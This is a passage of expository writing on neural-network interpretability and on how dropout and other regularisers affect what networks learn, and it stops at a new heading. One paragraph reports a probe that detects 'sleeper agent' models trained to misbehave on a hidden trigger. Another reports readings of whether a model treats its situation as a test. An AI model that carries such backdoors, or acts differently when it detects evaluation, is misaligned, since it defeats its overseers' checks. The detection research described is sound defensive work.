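The items come without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and suggests a label based on what the passages have in common.

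*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that an autoencoder can rebuild a layer's activity perfectly and still give the wrong strengths for its features. In the example, a layer of two numbers holds three features, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Feature 1 alone determines the first number, which is 0.5. Features 2 and 3 push the second number in opposite directions, so it equals 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. An autoencoder that has learned the correct directions for all three features receives only 0.5 and 0.2, and gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These rebuild both numbers without error, but feature 2, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 has disappeared.

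Cui and colleagues prove that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are so sparse that two are hardly ever active at once. Their proof concerns a simplified autoencoder and assumes that real layers store features much as the toy models of superposition do. The proof does not establish how often this failure occurs in a language model, but it means that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features are right.

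### Testing a proposed feature

The label on a dictionary item is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the item while the model runs. Suppose an item is labeled "Paris" because it is active in passages about Paris. If the label is right and the model uses the item, switching it off should make the model worse at questions about Paris, and strengthening it should bring Paris into answers about other things. Neither change should affect much else. Barez and colleagues recommend all of these checks before treating an item as a meaningful part of the model.

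When switching off part of a network has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other parts may compensate. When researchers switched off some attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, other heads took over their function. Later layers can also compensate for a missing earlier layer. If switching off the Paris item has no effect, the model may not use it, or may carry the same information elsewhere.

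A method that takes less work is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects some property of the input from the model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers built the detector from the difference in activity between answering yes and answering no to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal inputs with a score of over 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A modeller could use the detector to identify the behaviour without knowing how the network produced it.

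### When dictionaries disagree

Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained on the same activity, differing only in random seed, often share fewer than half of their items. This suggests that the items are not simply the model's features. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, and rare ones vary more.

The amount of agreement depends on the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives these figures for dictionaries of three sizes:

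| Items in the dictionary | Items with a match under another seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest dictionary also allowed 64 active items at a time instead of 32, so its size may not be the only reason for the lower agreement. It still had far more matched items than the others. A larger dictionary may therefore produce more reliable items as well as more unreliable ones.

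Agreement between seeds is only indirect evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) expresses doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition, and says that faithfulness to the network's mechanism is probably more important than consistency. Two dictionaries that divide the same activity differently could both help predict what the model does. Conversely, the same training method could lead to the same mistake with every seed.

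Autoencoders have some well-known failures. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may never, or almost never, activate. In another failure, called absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over that case. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss the word without any warning.

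Researchers can also find convincing items in networks that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on language models with random weights. In an automated test of how well labels predicted the items' activity, these dictionaries scored about as well as dictionaries from trained models. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so an item can pick out a word or a type of passage even though the network was never trained. Barez and colleagues describe a related result for methods that match a network's activity to a proposed algorithm. A complex enough matching function can fit the algorithm even to a random network.

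Given these results, a sensible label and a good labelling score are not enough to show that a network learned a feature. Researchers also need to run the same analysis on an untrained network to see how much of the apparent success comes from the text and the method. The features found in trained models may still be real, since an intervention can show that a feature affects the model's answers.

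### Tracing circuits in Claude

A dictionary lists possible features but does not show how the model combines them. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing how features interact in its Claude models. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a block of units from its input. In Anthropic's version, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Researchers replace the model's blocks of units with these predictions, then draw a graph of which features influence one another and the answer.

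The replacement only approximates the original model. Barez and colleagues report that, in an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model and add a correction at each layer so that the activity matches exactly. The graph then describes the real computation on that prompt, but nobody has explained the activity in the corrections, and the graph does not show what produced the attention pattern.

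Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one success, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, its activity already represented possible final words for the next one, such as "rabbit". Training had rewarded the model for predicting the next token, and no one had programmed it to plan a rhyme.

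The researchers found a satisfying explanation for a quarter of the prompts they tried, despite having full access to the model's weights and a tool built for the purpose. They chose the prompts themselves, and each graph covers a single prompt and leaves part of the activity unexplained, so this result does not mean that they understand a quarter of the model.

### Putting activity into words

Dictionaries and graphs also take effort to read, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. The company's newer method produces ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It starts with two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to turn the activity at a certain layer into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from that text alone.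 Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding.

Since the second copy sees only the text, the text has to carry information about the activity. But it can score well on rebuilding without being true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the passages the model was reading, and later penalise large departures from that starting point. After training on the summaries, the pair typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activity. The finished versions, for models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, account for 60% to 80%. The text does not capture the rest, which could include features that matter a great deal for certain answers but add little to the total variation.

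Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. The text describing the model's activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model as it ran. About half the time, the couplet then ended with a word such as "mouse" or "house". Some of the new endings were odd. The text therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

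The method also helped Anthropic understand why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the texts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Anthropic had the data, code and weights all along, but it found the faulty examples only after a reading of the model's activity suggested where to look.

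The texts can also contain false statements. For a passage that mentioned a historical dynasty, a text might name a king who did not appear in the passage. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. They can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but they can't check in this way whether the model represents its situation as a test. They therefore compared conversations, and found that the texts mentioned testing more often for actual tests than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

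Barez and colleagues report reasons for caution about this family of methods. A network that describes activity may work out what the original passage said and then guess the rest, and one group found that it could pass standard tests of such descriptions without access to the model's activity. Another group found that AI agents with tools for reading activity predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcripts. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their method helped agents discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. These results come from different tools and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but a plausible description needs testing against what someone could infer from the text alone.

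Another method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activity at one layer would affect later outputs, averages this effect over many prompts, and lists the tokens that the current activity would promote. It does not require training a network to write descriptions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier lists were noisy, and later ones mostly reflected what the model was about to write. Because the lens lists only single tokens, "photo" might refer to photographs or be the beginning of "photoperiodism".

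### Fully open models

Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, training data and training code of its OLMo language models, along with copies of the models saved during training. OLMo is therefore a good test of how much remains unknown about a model after its developer has released all of this material.

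Someone who downloads all of this can answer any question about OLMo's architecture, loss or training examples. The institute's OLMoTrace tool searches the training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. If the model states a false date, the tool may find a web page with the same error. That page is a plausible source, but the match does not show which features the model used, or whether it would have given the same date without training on the page.

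The OLMo download does not include a list of the model's features. To learn what a layer represents, a researcher must train a dictionary, label its items and test them by intervention, as Anthropic's researchers do with Claude.

Openness makes the research easier to do and to check. Anyone can train a second dictionary on OLMo with another seed, or run the same analysis on a copy with random weights. They can follow a feature through training using the saved copies, as Nanda and colleagues followed their five frequencies, and search the training data for faulty examples like those that made Claude switch languages. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could challenge the distinction between Clock and Pizza partly because Zhong and colleagues had put their trained networks online.

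## How dropout works and what it hides from the modeller

The digit classifier's modeller used no regulariser, yet the features the network learned are still unknown. Sullivan holds that regularisation such as dropout leaves a modeller knowing even less. Judging this claim requires separating what dropout does during training from its effect on the finished network.

### The algorithm

Dropout is a remedy for co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on one another's exact behaviour. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that ordinary training can change a unit so that it corrects the mistakes of other units, an arrangement that may fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. The paper compares this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each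 are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts.

The modeller chooses a dropout rate p, the probability of switching a unit off. (Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping it.) At each training step, the software does the following:

1. It draws a random mask, a list with one entry for each unit in the layer. Each entry is 0 with probability p and otherwise 1.
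2. It multiplies each unit's output by the unit's entry in the mask, which sets some outputs to zero, and multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p).
3. It computes the loss and the derivatives with the mask in place, and updates the weights.
4. It draws a new mask for the next step.

Suppose four units have outputs of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the dropout rate is 0.5, and the mask keeps the first and last. The next layer receives 1.6, 0, 0 and 2. Each unit's output is zero half the time and double its normal value the other half, so its average is unchanged.

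Each example in a batch usually has its own mask. A unit gets no adjustment from an example whose mask turns it off, so at a dropout rate of 0.5 each hidden unit in the digit classifier would learn from about 128 of the 256 images in a batch.

After training, the modeller turns off the masks and the scaling. The dropout step then passes its input on unchanged, according to *Dropout*, a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch. Srivastava and colleagues originally left the surviving outputs unscaled during training and shrank the weights afterwards, which has the same effect if the modeller adjusts the learning rate and starting weights to match.

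Srivastava and colleagues tested several regularisers on handwritten digits, using the same network design with three hidden layers. The error on new images was 1.62% with a penalty on squared weights and 1.25% with the same penalty plus dropout.

### Sullivan's claim

In describing how modellers build a network, Sullivan writes that dropout increases implementation black boxing because the modeller does not know which weights or activations "will be deployed in a given iteration". (The mention of weights covers a variant that switches off individual connections instead of whole units.)

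An iteration is a training step, although the word "deployed" could suggest a network in everyday use. Sullivan discusses the trained network only in the next paragraph, which does not mention dropout. An ordinary deployed model has no dropout masks, so the modeller knows that every unit takes part in every answer, whatever else about the model remains unknown.

Sullivan does not think that dropout makes the whole training process a black box, and random moves did no harm in Schelling's model.

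The modeller cannot predict from the code which hidden units dropout will turn off when the digit classifier sees its thousandth image. The modeller also cannot predict the starting weights or the order of the images, which the software draws at random with or without dropout.

### Masks can be recovered

Anyone with the seed can also reproduce the random masks. Software takes them from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a seed into a long series of numbers that look random. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) states that a program will produce the same series each time it runs with the same seed in the same environment, provided the user has removed other sources of variation.

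Training software relies on being able to reproduce a dropout mask. Backpropagation has to use the same mask as the calculation that produced the output, or the derivatives will be wrong. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a single attention head needs a mask with about 16.8 million entries. *FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a faster way to compute attention, avoids storing the mask by saving the state of the random number generator and regenerating the mask to compute the derivatives. PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* saves memory by calculating part of the network twice, and by default it restores the generator's state so that dropout switches off the same units both times.

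A seed on its own may be useless as a record after a few years, because PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across versions of the library, or between a CPU and a GPU. The modeller of a small network can save the masks instead. Ten passes through 60,000 images would use 600,000 masks of 256 entries each, which would fit in about 19 megabytes.

In Creel's terms, a modeller who has not looked at the masks lacks some run transparency, but can usually recover it. Tracing why a weight ended up at a certain value requires knowing which images affected it, and that depends on the masks. Dropout therefore adds a little to learning opacity. Not knowing the masks does not add to the opacity of the learned weights, because a complete list of masks would record when each unit was off but not what it detects.

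### How dropout changes the weights

A better argument that dropout could make a deployed model harder to understand applies even if the modeller knows every mask. Training with dropout produces different weights from training without it, and the difference remains once the masks are no longer applied.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single output that adds up the contributions of several units. Let hᵢ be the activity of unit i, wᵢ its outgoing weight and t the correct output, and let the loss be the squared error. Without dropout, unit i contributes wᵢhᵢ. With dropout, it contributes wᵢhᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and otherwise nothing. The average contribution is still wᵢhᵢ, but it now has a variance, which is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

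wᵢ²hᵢ²/(1 − p) − wᵢ²hᵢ² = p/(1 − p) × wᵢ²hᵢ²

The software switches units off independently, so their variances add up. The average squared error of a varying output is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Averaged over all masks, the loss is therefore:

(t − Σ wᵢhᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss. The right-hand term is a penalty that dropout adds without anyone having written it into the program.

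Suppose the correct output is 1 and every unit involved has an activity of 1. The dropout rate p is 0.5, so the factor p/(1 − p) is 1. A single unit with a weight of 1 gives the correct output when dropout is off, and its penalty is 1² = 1. Four identical units with weights of 0.25 also give the correct output, but their total penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

Working through the masks confirms this. The single unit's output is always either 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1. With four units, large errors are rare:

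| Units left on | Probability | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 |

The average squared error is 0.25. Dropout thus favours having several units carry the same feature. Theـstrength of this effect depends heavily on the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1, the factor is 1/9, so the error is about 0.11 for one unit and 0.03 for four.

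Weight decay, unlike dropout, does not favour copies. Suppose each ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the penalty is the sum of all squared weights. One unit with both weights equal to 1 has a penalty of 2. Four units that split its output equally have their lowest penalty when every weight is 0.5, and that penalty is also 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The dropout penalty depends on wᵢhᵢ, each unit's contribution to the output. Rescaling a unit's weights without changing its contribution leaves this penalty unchanged, but dividing the contribution among more units lowers it.

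Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive the same penalty for linear regression, apart from a factor of ½ that comes from their definition of the loss. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is only approximate, and each example adds less to the penalty when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Examples where an input is zero add nothing to the penalty on that input's weight. Dropout therefore penalises the weights of rare but informative inputs only lightly. In a simulation with 50 such inputs among 1,000 useless ones, logistic regression classified 73% of the relevant test cases correctly with dropout, compared with 66% with a penalty on squared weights.

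These results do not apply directly to deep networks. The calculation treats the activities as fixed, but training changes them along with the weights, and several layers may have masks at once. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such formulas become weaker with each added layer.

They also argue against the idea that dropout produces copies. Duplicating every hidden unit could protect a network, but they call this "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. A unit used as a fourth loop detector can't detect anything else. They expect units in the same layer to keep learning different things, and report that dropout made individual units look more like edge and stroke detectors.

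Four units that respond to different parts of a loop would reduce the penalty as much as exact copies would, provided all four are active when the loop is present. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect dropout to spread work over more units, but it does not determine what each unit will detect.

### Removing one unit at a time

A redundant code can mislead someone who removes a unit to learn what it does. Suppose the output in the example measures evidence for a closed loop, and a network answers 8 whenever the output is above 0.4. With a single loop detector, removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0 and changes the answer. With four, removing any one of them lowers the output to 0.75, and the network still answers 8. A researcher who removed each unit in turn and looked only at the answers would conclude that none of the four mattered, although the answer depends entirely on them.

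The researcher would have to remove three hidden units together to change the digit classifier's answer. The classifier has 256 hidden units, so there are 256 single removals to try but 2,763,520 groups of three.

The redundant code interferes with one common test, but other methods would be less likely to miss the feature. Measuring the output instead of the final answer would reveal a drop of 0.25 each time. Comparing the units' activity on a few hundred images would show that four always respond together, so the researcher could remove them as a group. Redundancy may even make the feature easier to find by searching for units that respond to loops, since the search would have four chances of success instead of one.

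Single removals can also mislead in a network trained without dropout, as when some attention heads take over from missing ones.

### Leaving dropout on

Some modellers keep the masks on after training to estimate how uncertain a network is. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The modeller runs the same input through the network many times with a different mask each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty.

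Gal and Ghahramani justify this method with Bayesian statistics, which uses many possible sets of weights, each counted according to how well it fits the data, instead of one best set. They prove that training with dropout is equivalent to an approximate version of this for a certain kind of statistical model. In one experiment, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For a date far outside the data, a network with dropout switched off predicted a senseless value with high confidence. With dropout on, the predictions were still senseless, but their wide spread gave warning of this. A post office sorting machine could use such a warning to pass an unclear postcode to a person.

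Here Sullivan's remark does describe a network in use, because the user cannot predict which units will take part in the next pass. But the user chose this variation to measure it, and can record the masks as easily as during training.

The spread, used as an estimate of uncertainty, depends on how the task is divided among the units, which the modeller does not know. It therefore does not directly measure how much the network has learned. In the example above, the networks with one and four loop detectors both output exactly 1 when dropout is off. With dropout on at a rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of the output is 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second.

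*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares Monte Carlo dropout with more traditional Bayesian methods. In the paper's experiments, Monte Carlo dropout often failed to show greater uncertainty for inputs beyond the training data or in gaps within it, where a warning is most useful.

Researchers also apply the method to language models. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) runs a model 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.1 and separates two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. If every pass gives two possible next tokens a 50% chance each, the passes match, and the uncertainty comes from the text, where either token could follow. If half the passes give nearly all the probability to one token and half give it to the other, the average is still about 50% each, but the passes differ,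 and the uncertainty comes from the model. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement when training a small model on a larger one's predictions, so that the small model can ignore the least reliable ones.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, switch units off for a different purpose, to detect questions outside a specialised model's field. In two medical language models, one for eye disease and one for mental health, they removed units from a layer until the meaning of the answer changed. They expected familiar questions to survive more removals because the model would represent them more redundantly. The method distinguished familiar from unfamiliar questions better than three alternatives, but all three were simpler versions of the same procedure. The program lists a layer's most active units and removes them in order, starting with the least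 active on the list. Despite the method's name, the choice of units is therefore not random, and the user knows exactly which ones are missing.

Leaving random masks on can also make a model's answers less accurate. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, tested 19 small language models on true-or-false questions, with 100 passes each. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing. The largest of these models had about 355 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

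### How widely modellers use dropout now

Dropout was once close to standard, but it has become less common in the training of large language models. Its inventors used a rate of 0.5 in 2012. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, from 2019 and 2020, all used 0.1, and the developers of more recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout at all.

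The main reason developers omit dropout from pretraining, the long first stage of training, is that they now have enough text to show a model most passages only once. The model then has little opportunity to memorise them, so there is less overfitting to prevent. Liu and colleagues tested this by training BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout. The models trained without it were better at predicting text and scored higher on tests of grammar and reading. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the experiment supports omitting dropout but doesn't directly test it at full scale.

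*Reducing the Cost of Dropout in Flash-Attention by Hiding RNG with GEMM* (2024) reports that dropout's use has also been limited because generating the random numbers slows training so much. The paper also states that Llama's developers did use dropout, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that they reported none. A model may have been trained with dropout even if its developers did not report it, and the finished weights include no record of whether it was used.

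Dropout remains useful when a model sees the same data many times. Liu and colleagues switched it back on for fine-tuning, a later stage in which they trained repeatedly on a small set of examples. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 in the blocks of ordinary units raised its average score on six tests from 46.83% to 51.30%, while stronger weight decay raised it to 49.95%. A dropout rate of 0.5 was too high. Gao and colleagues chose this set-up because the supply of good new text is levelling off. If developers respond by repeating their data more often, dropout could return to pretraining.

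## Experiments on dropout and other regularisers

The penalty formula suggests that dropout spreads features over several units, but only experiments can show whether this happens in deep networks and whether it makes them easier or harder for people to interpret. Researchers have examined individual units or whole layers, counted features, or tried to change a fact that a model had learned. Their results support different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

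### Reading one unit at a time

Srivastava and colleagues, who invented dropout, published the earliest evidence. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on handwritten digits. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, like the digit classifier, but only one network used dropout, at a rate of 0.5. When they drew each unit's weights as a picture, the units trained without dropout did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own, while those trained with it seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image. Both networks reproduced new digits about equally well, so a difference in performance does not explain the contrast.

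Dropout also reduced the units' average activity on a batch of test images from about 2.0 to 0.7, and left far more of the values at or near zero. The lower average means little by itself, because rescaling the units could produce it. The zeros are better evidence because rescaling cannot turn a positive value into zero. A unit that is usually off is also easier to label, because a person can concentrate on the few images that activate it.

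The researchers compared one pair of networks and judged the pictures by eye. The same paper contains a counterexample, a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is an older kind of network that learns which patterns are probable in its data. It learned sharply defined strokes without dropout and coarser features with it. Its activity also became sparser with dropout, so sparser activity does not guarantee clearer features.

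*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), added further tests. The researchers assembled a large set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. For most concepts, people had marked exactly which pixels showed them.

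The program marks the places where the activity of one unit in a convolutional network is in the top 0.5% of its range of responses, then compares them with the pixels labelled for each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over all the images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels makes the unit a lamp detector. The researchers report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

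"Network Dissection" summarises a layer by the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. As a check, people judged whether the automatic labels described the images that activated each unit most. For the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people.

One experiment shows that accuracy has little to do with this score. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, replacing each unit's output with a mixture of all 256 outputs. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. They also retrained the later layers of a similar network, with and without the rotation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. A regulariser could therefore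 make units much harder to label without visibly affecting a network's accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues then compared ways of training the place-recognition network. The standard version, with dropout in the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones, was about 50.0% accurate. Three repeats from different starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, accuracy was slightly lower, at 49.2%, and the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

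This result mildly favours dropout. In the human check, people accepted 75% of the labels for object units in the last convolutional layer but only 39% for texture units, so the additional texture detectors may be less reliable. However, the comparison includes only one network without dropout. Dropout also acted on later layers rather than on the units that the researchers scored, so it could affect those units only by changing the derivatives that reached them during training.

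The change was larger with batch normalisation, which adjusts each unit's activity to a standard average and spread over a batch of examples. Modellers use it mainly to speed up training, but Zhou and colleagues group it with dropout as a regulariser. It raised accuracy to 50.5% and, by their account, significantly reduced the number of concepts with a detector. They suggest that it makes a layer easier to rotate during training, with much the same result as their deliberate rotation. This intuition is incomplete, because standard batch normalisation adjusts each unit separately and does not mix them as a rotation would.

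### Redundant and polysemantic codes

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give a reason to expect dropout to make individual units harder to read. They treat a network as a series of noisy channels. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without dropout, D the dropout rate and N the number of layers that use it. If the network has no redundancy, each of these layers loses a fraction D of whatever information is left, and the amount that gets through is roughly:

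C(1 − D)ᴺ

With a redundant code, each layer can restore what the previous mask removed before the next mask applies. The losses then do not build up, and the amount that gets through is roughly:

C(1 − D)

At a dropout rate of 0.2, a network with five such layers transmits about 0.33C without redundancy and 0.8C with it. With ten layers, the figures are 0.11C and 0.8C, so redundancy matters more in deeper networks.

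The redundancy can take forms other than copies. Suppose a layer has four units to store two unrelated features, of strengths a and b. The table compares three ways to store them.

| Code | Outputs of the four units | Units that respond to exactly one feature | Pairs of units whose loss destroys a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | a, b, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Copies | a, a, b, b | 4 | 2 of 6 |
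| Mixtures | a, b, a + b, a + 2b | 2 | None |

With mixtures, any two units are enough to recover both features. If the first two are off, subtracting the third output from the fourth gives b, and subtracting b from the third gives a. Mixtures therefore protect the features better than the same number of copies, which is why Srivastava and colleagues thought copying was a poor solution. But two of the four units in the mixed code are polysemantic, while each copy is easy to interpret on its own.

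The example makes mixtures look slightly better than they are, because the subtraction requires knowing which units are off. Dropout does not pass this information to the next layer, so a real network would need more redundancy.

The formulas show that a redundant code would be useful under dropout, but not that training finds one. To test whether it does, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network only to pass on its input while dropout was on. Without redundancy, the information would have decayed exponentially from layer to layer, but it did not.

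They also trained an image autoencoder at dropout rates from 0% to 80%. For each layer, they found the direction along which its activity varied most, then the direction that accounted for the most remaining variation, and so on. In a highly redundant layer, a few directions carry nearly all the variation. Higher dropout rates generally made the variation fall faster from one direction to the next. At a rate of 20%, the kth direction carried roughly 1/k as much variation as the first.

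These results support the claim that dropout produces redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner did not label individual units in networks with different dropout rates, so the claim that the units also become more polysemantic rests on the coding argument.

Another of their tests suggests that the same networks could be easier to interpret as a whole. They showed the autoencoder a dot moving around a circle and calculated random weighted sums of all the units in a layer. With more dropout, these sums changed more smoothly as the dot moved and accounted for more of the variation in the input. This smoothness helps an investigator who has measured the sums at a few positions of the dot to estimate the values in between. However, Marshall and Kirchner call it "unclear" whether a redundant code helps people interpret a whole layer.

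Polysemantic units may also arise for reasons unrelated to redundancy. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that regularisation and noise can each produce such units even when a layer has enough units to give every feature its own. A post on the same research, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how one form of regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the hidden units' absolute activities, produces them.

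The experiment used a small network like those in the superposition experiments, but with at least as many hidden units as features. The penalty pushes every non-zero weight towards zero by the same amount, while the pressure to represent features accurately acts in the opposite direction and is stronger for larger weights. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature depends on a single unit, usually the one favoured by the random starting weights.

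Two features have a 1 in m chance of favouring the same unit, where m is the number of hidden units. Half the time, their weights on that unit have opposite signs. The network can then tell them apart, because one makes the unit's output positive and the other makes it negative, and training has no reason to separate them. For n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about:

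n²/4m

With 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units, and four in a layer of 4,096. The experiments across this range agreed well with the formula. By the same formula, the layer would need more than 16,000 units for the expected number to fall below one.

Each training input in this experiment contained only one feature. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemantic units would become much rarer if features often appeared together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the mechanism also appears in trained models.

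The penalty in this experiment concentrates each feature on one unit, whereas dropout tends to spread it across several. Dropout adds noise, so it might also produce accidental polysemanticity, but this experiment did not test that.

### Counting features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout led small networks to store fewer features in superposition. One might expect more if dropout makes units polysemantic.

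They first trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity. For each item in its dictionary, they calculated pᵢ, the item's share of the total activity over many inputs. They then combined the shares into a number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four items are equally active, F is 4. If one item accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. The measure therefore gives little weight to items that the network hardly uses. F divided by the number of units measures superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than units.

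The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden units and learned three tasks. In each task, the network had to decide whether four particular inputs contained an odd or even number of 1s. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and it fell most in narrow networks.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a layer that stores each feature redundantly, on several units, has less room for other features, so training drops the less important ones. In the table of codes above, the mixed code has two polysemantic units but stores only two features, although the layer has room for four. Dropout can therefore make more units polysemantic while reducing superposition.

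A simpler possible explanation is that the networks with more dropout learned less, since their accuracy fell along with their number of features. At a dropout rate of 0.9, a network with 16 hidden units has an average of 1.6 switched on, and about 19% of the time it has none. A network with 128 units has an average of about 13 switched on and almost never has none. Dropout would therefore harm narrow networks most under either explanation. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help separate the two.

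The feature count also depends on the size and settings of the sparse autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. They describe the dropout result as preliminary.

They applied the same measure to adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% when image classifiers had to distinguish two classes, but fell by up to 60% when they had to distinguish ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. The effect of adversarial training on a small network may therefore not reliably predict its effect on a large one, and the same could be true of dropout.

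### Changing a stored fact

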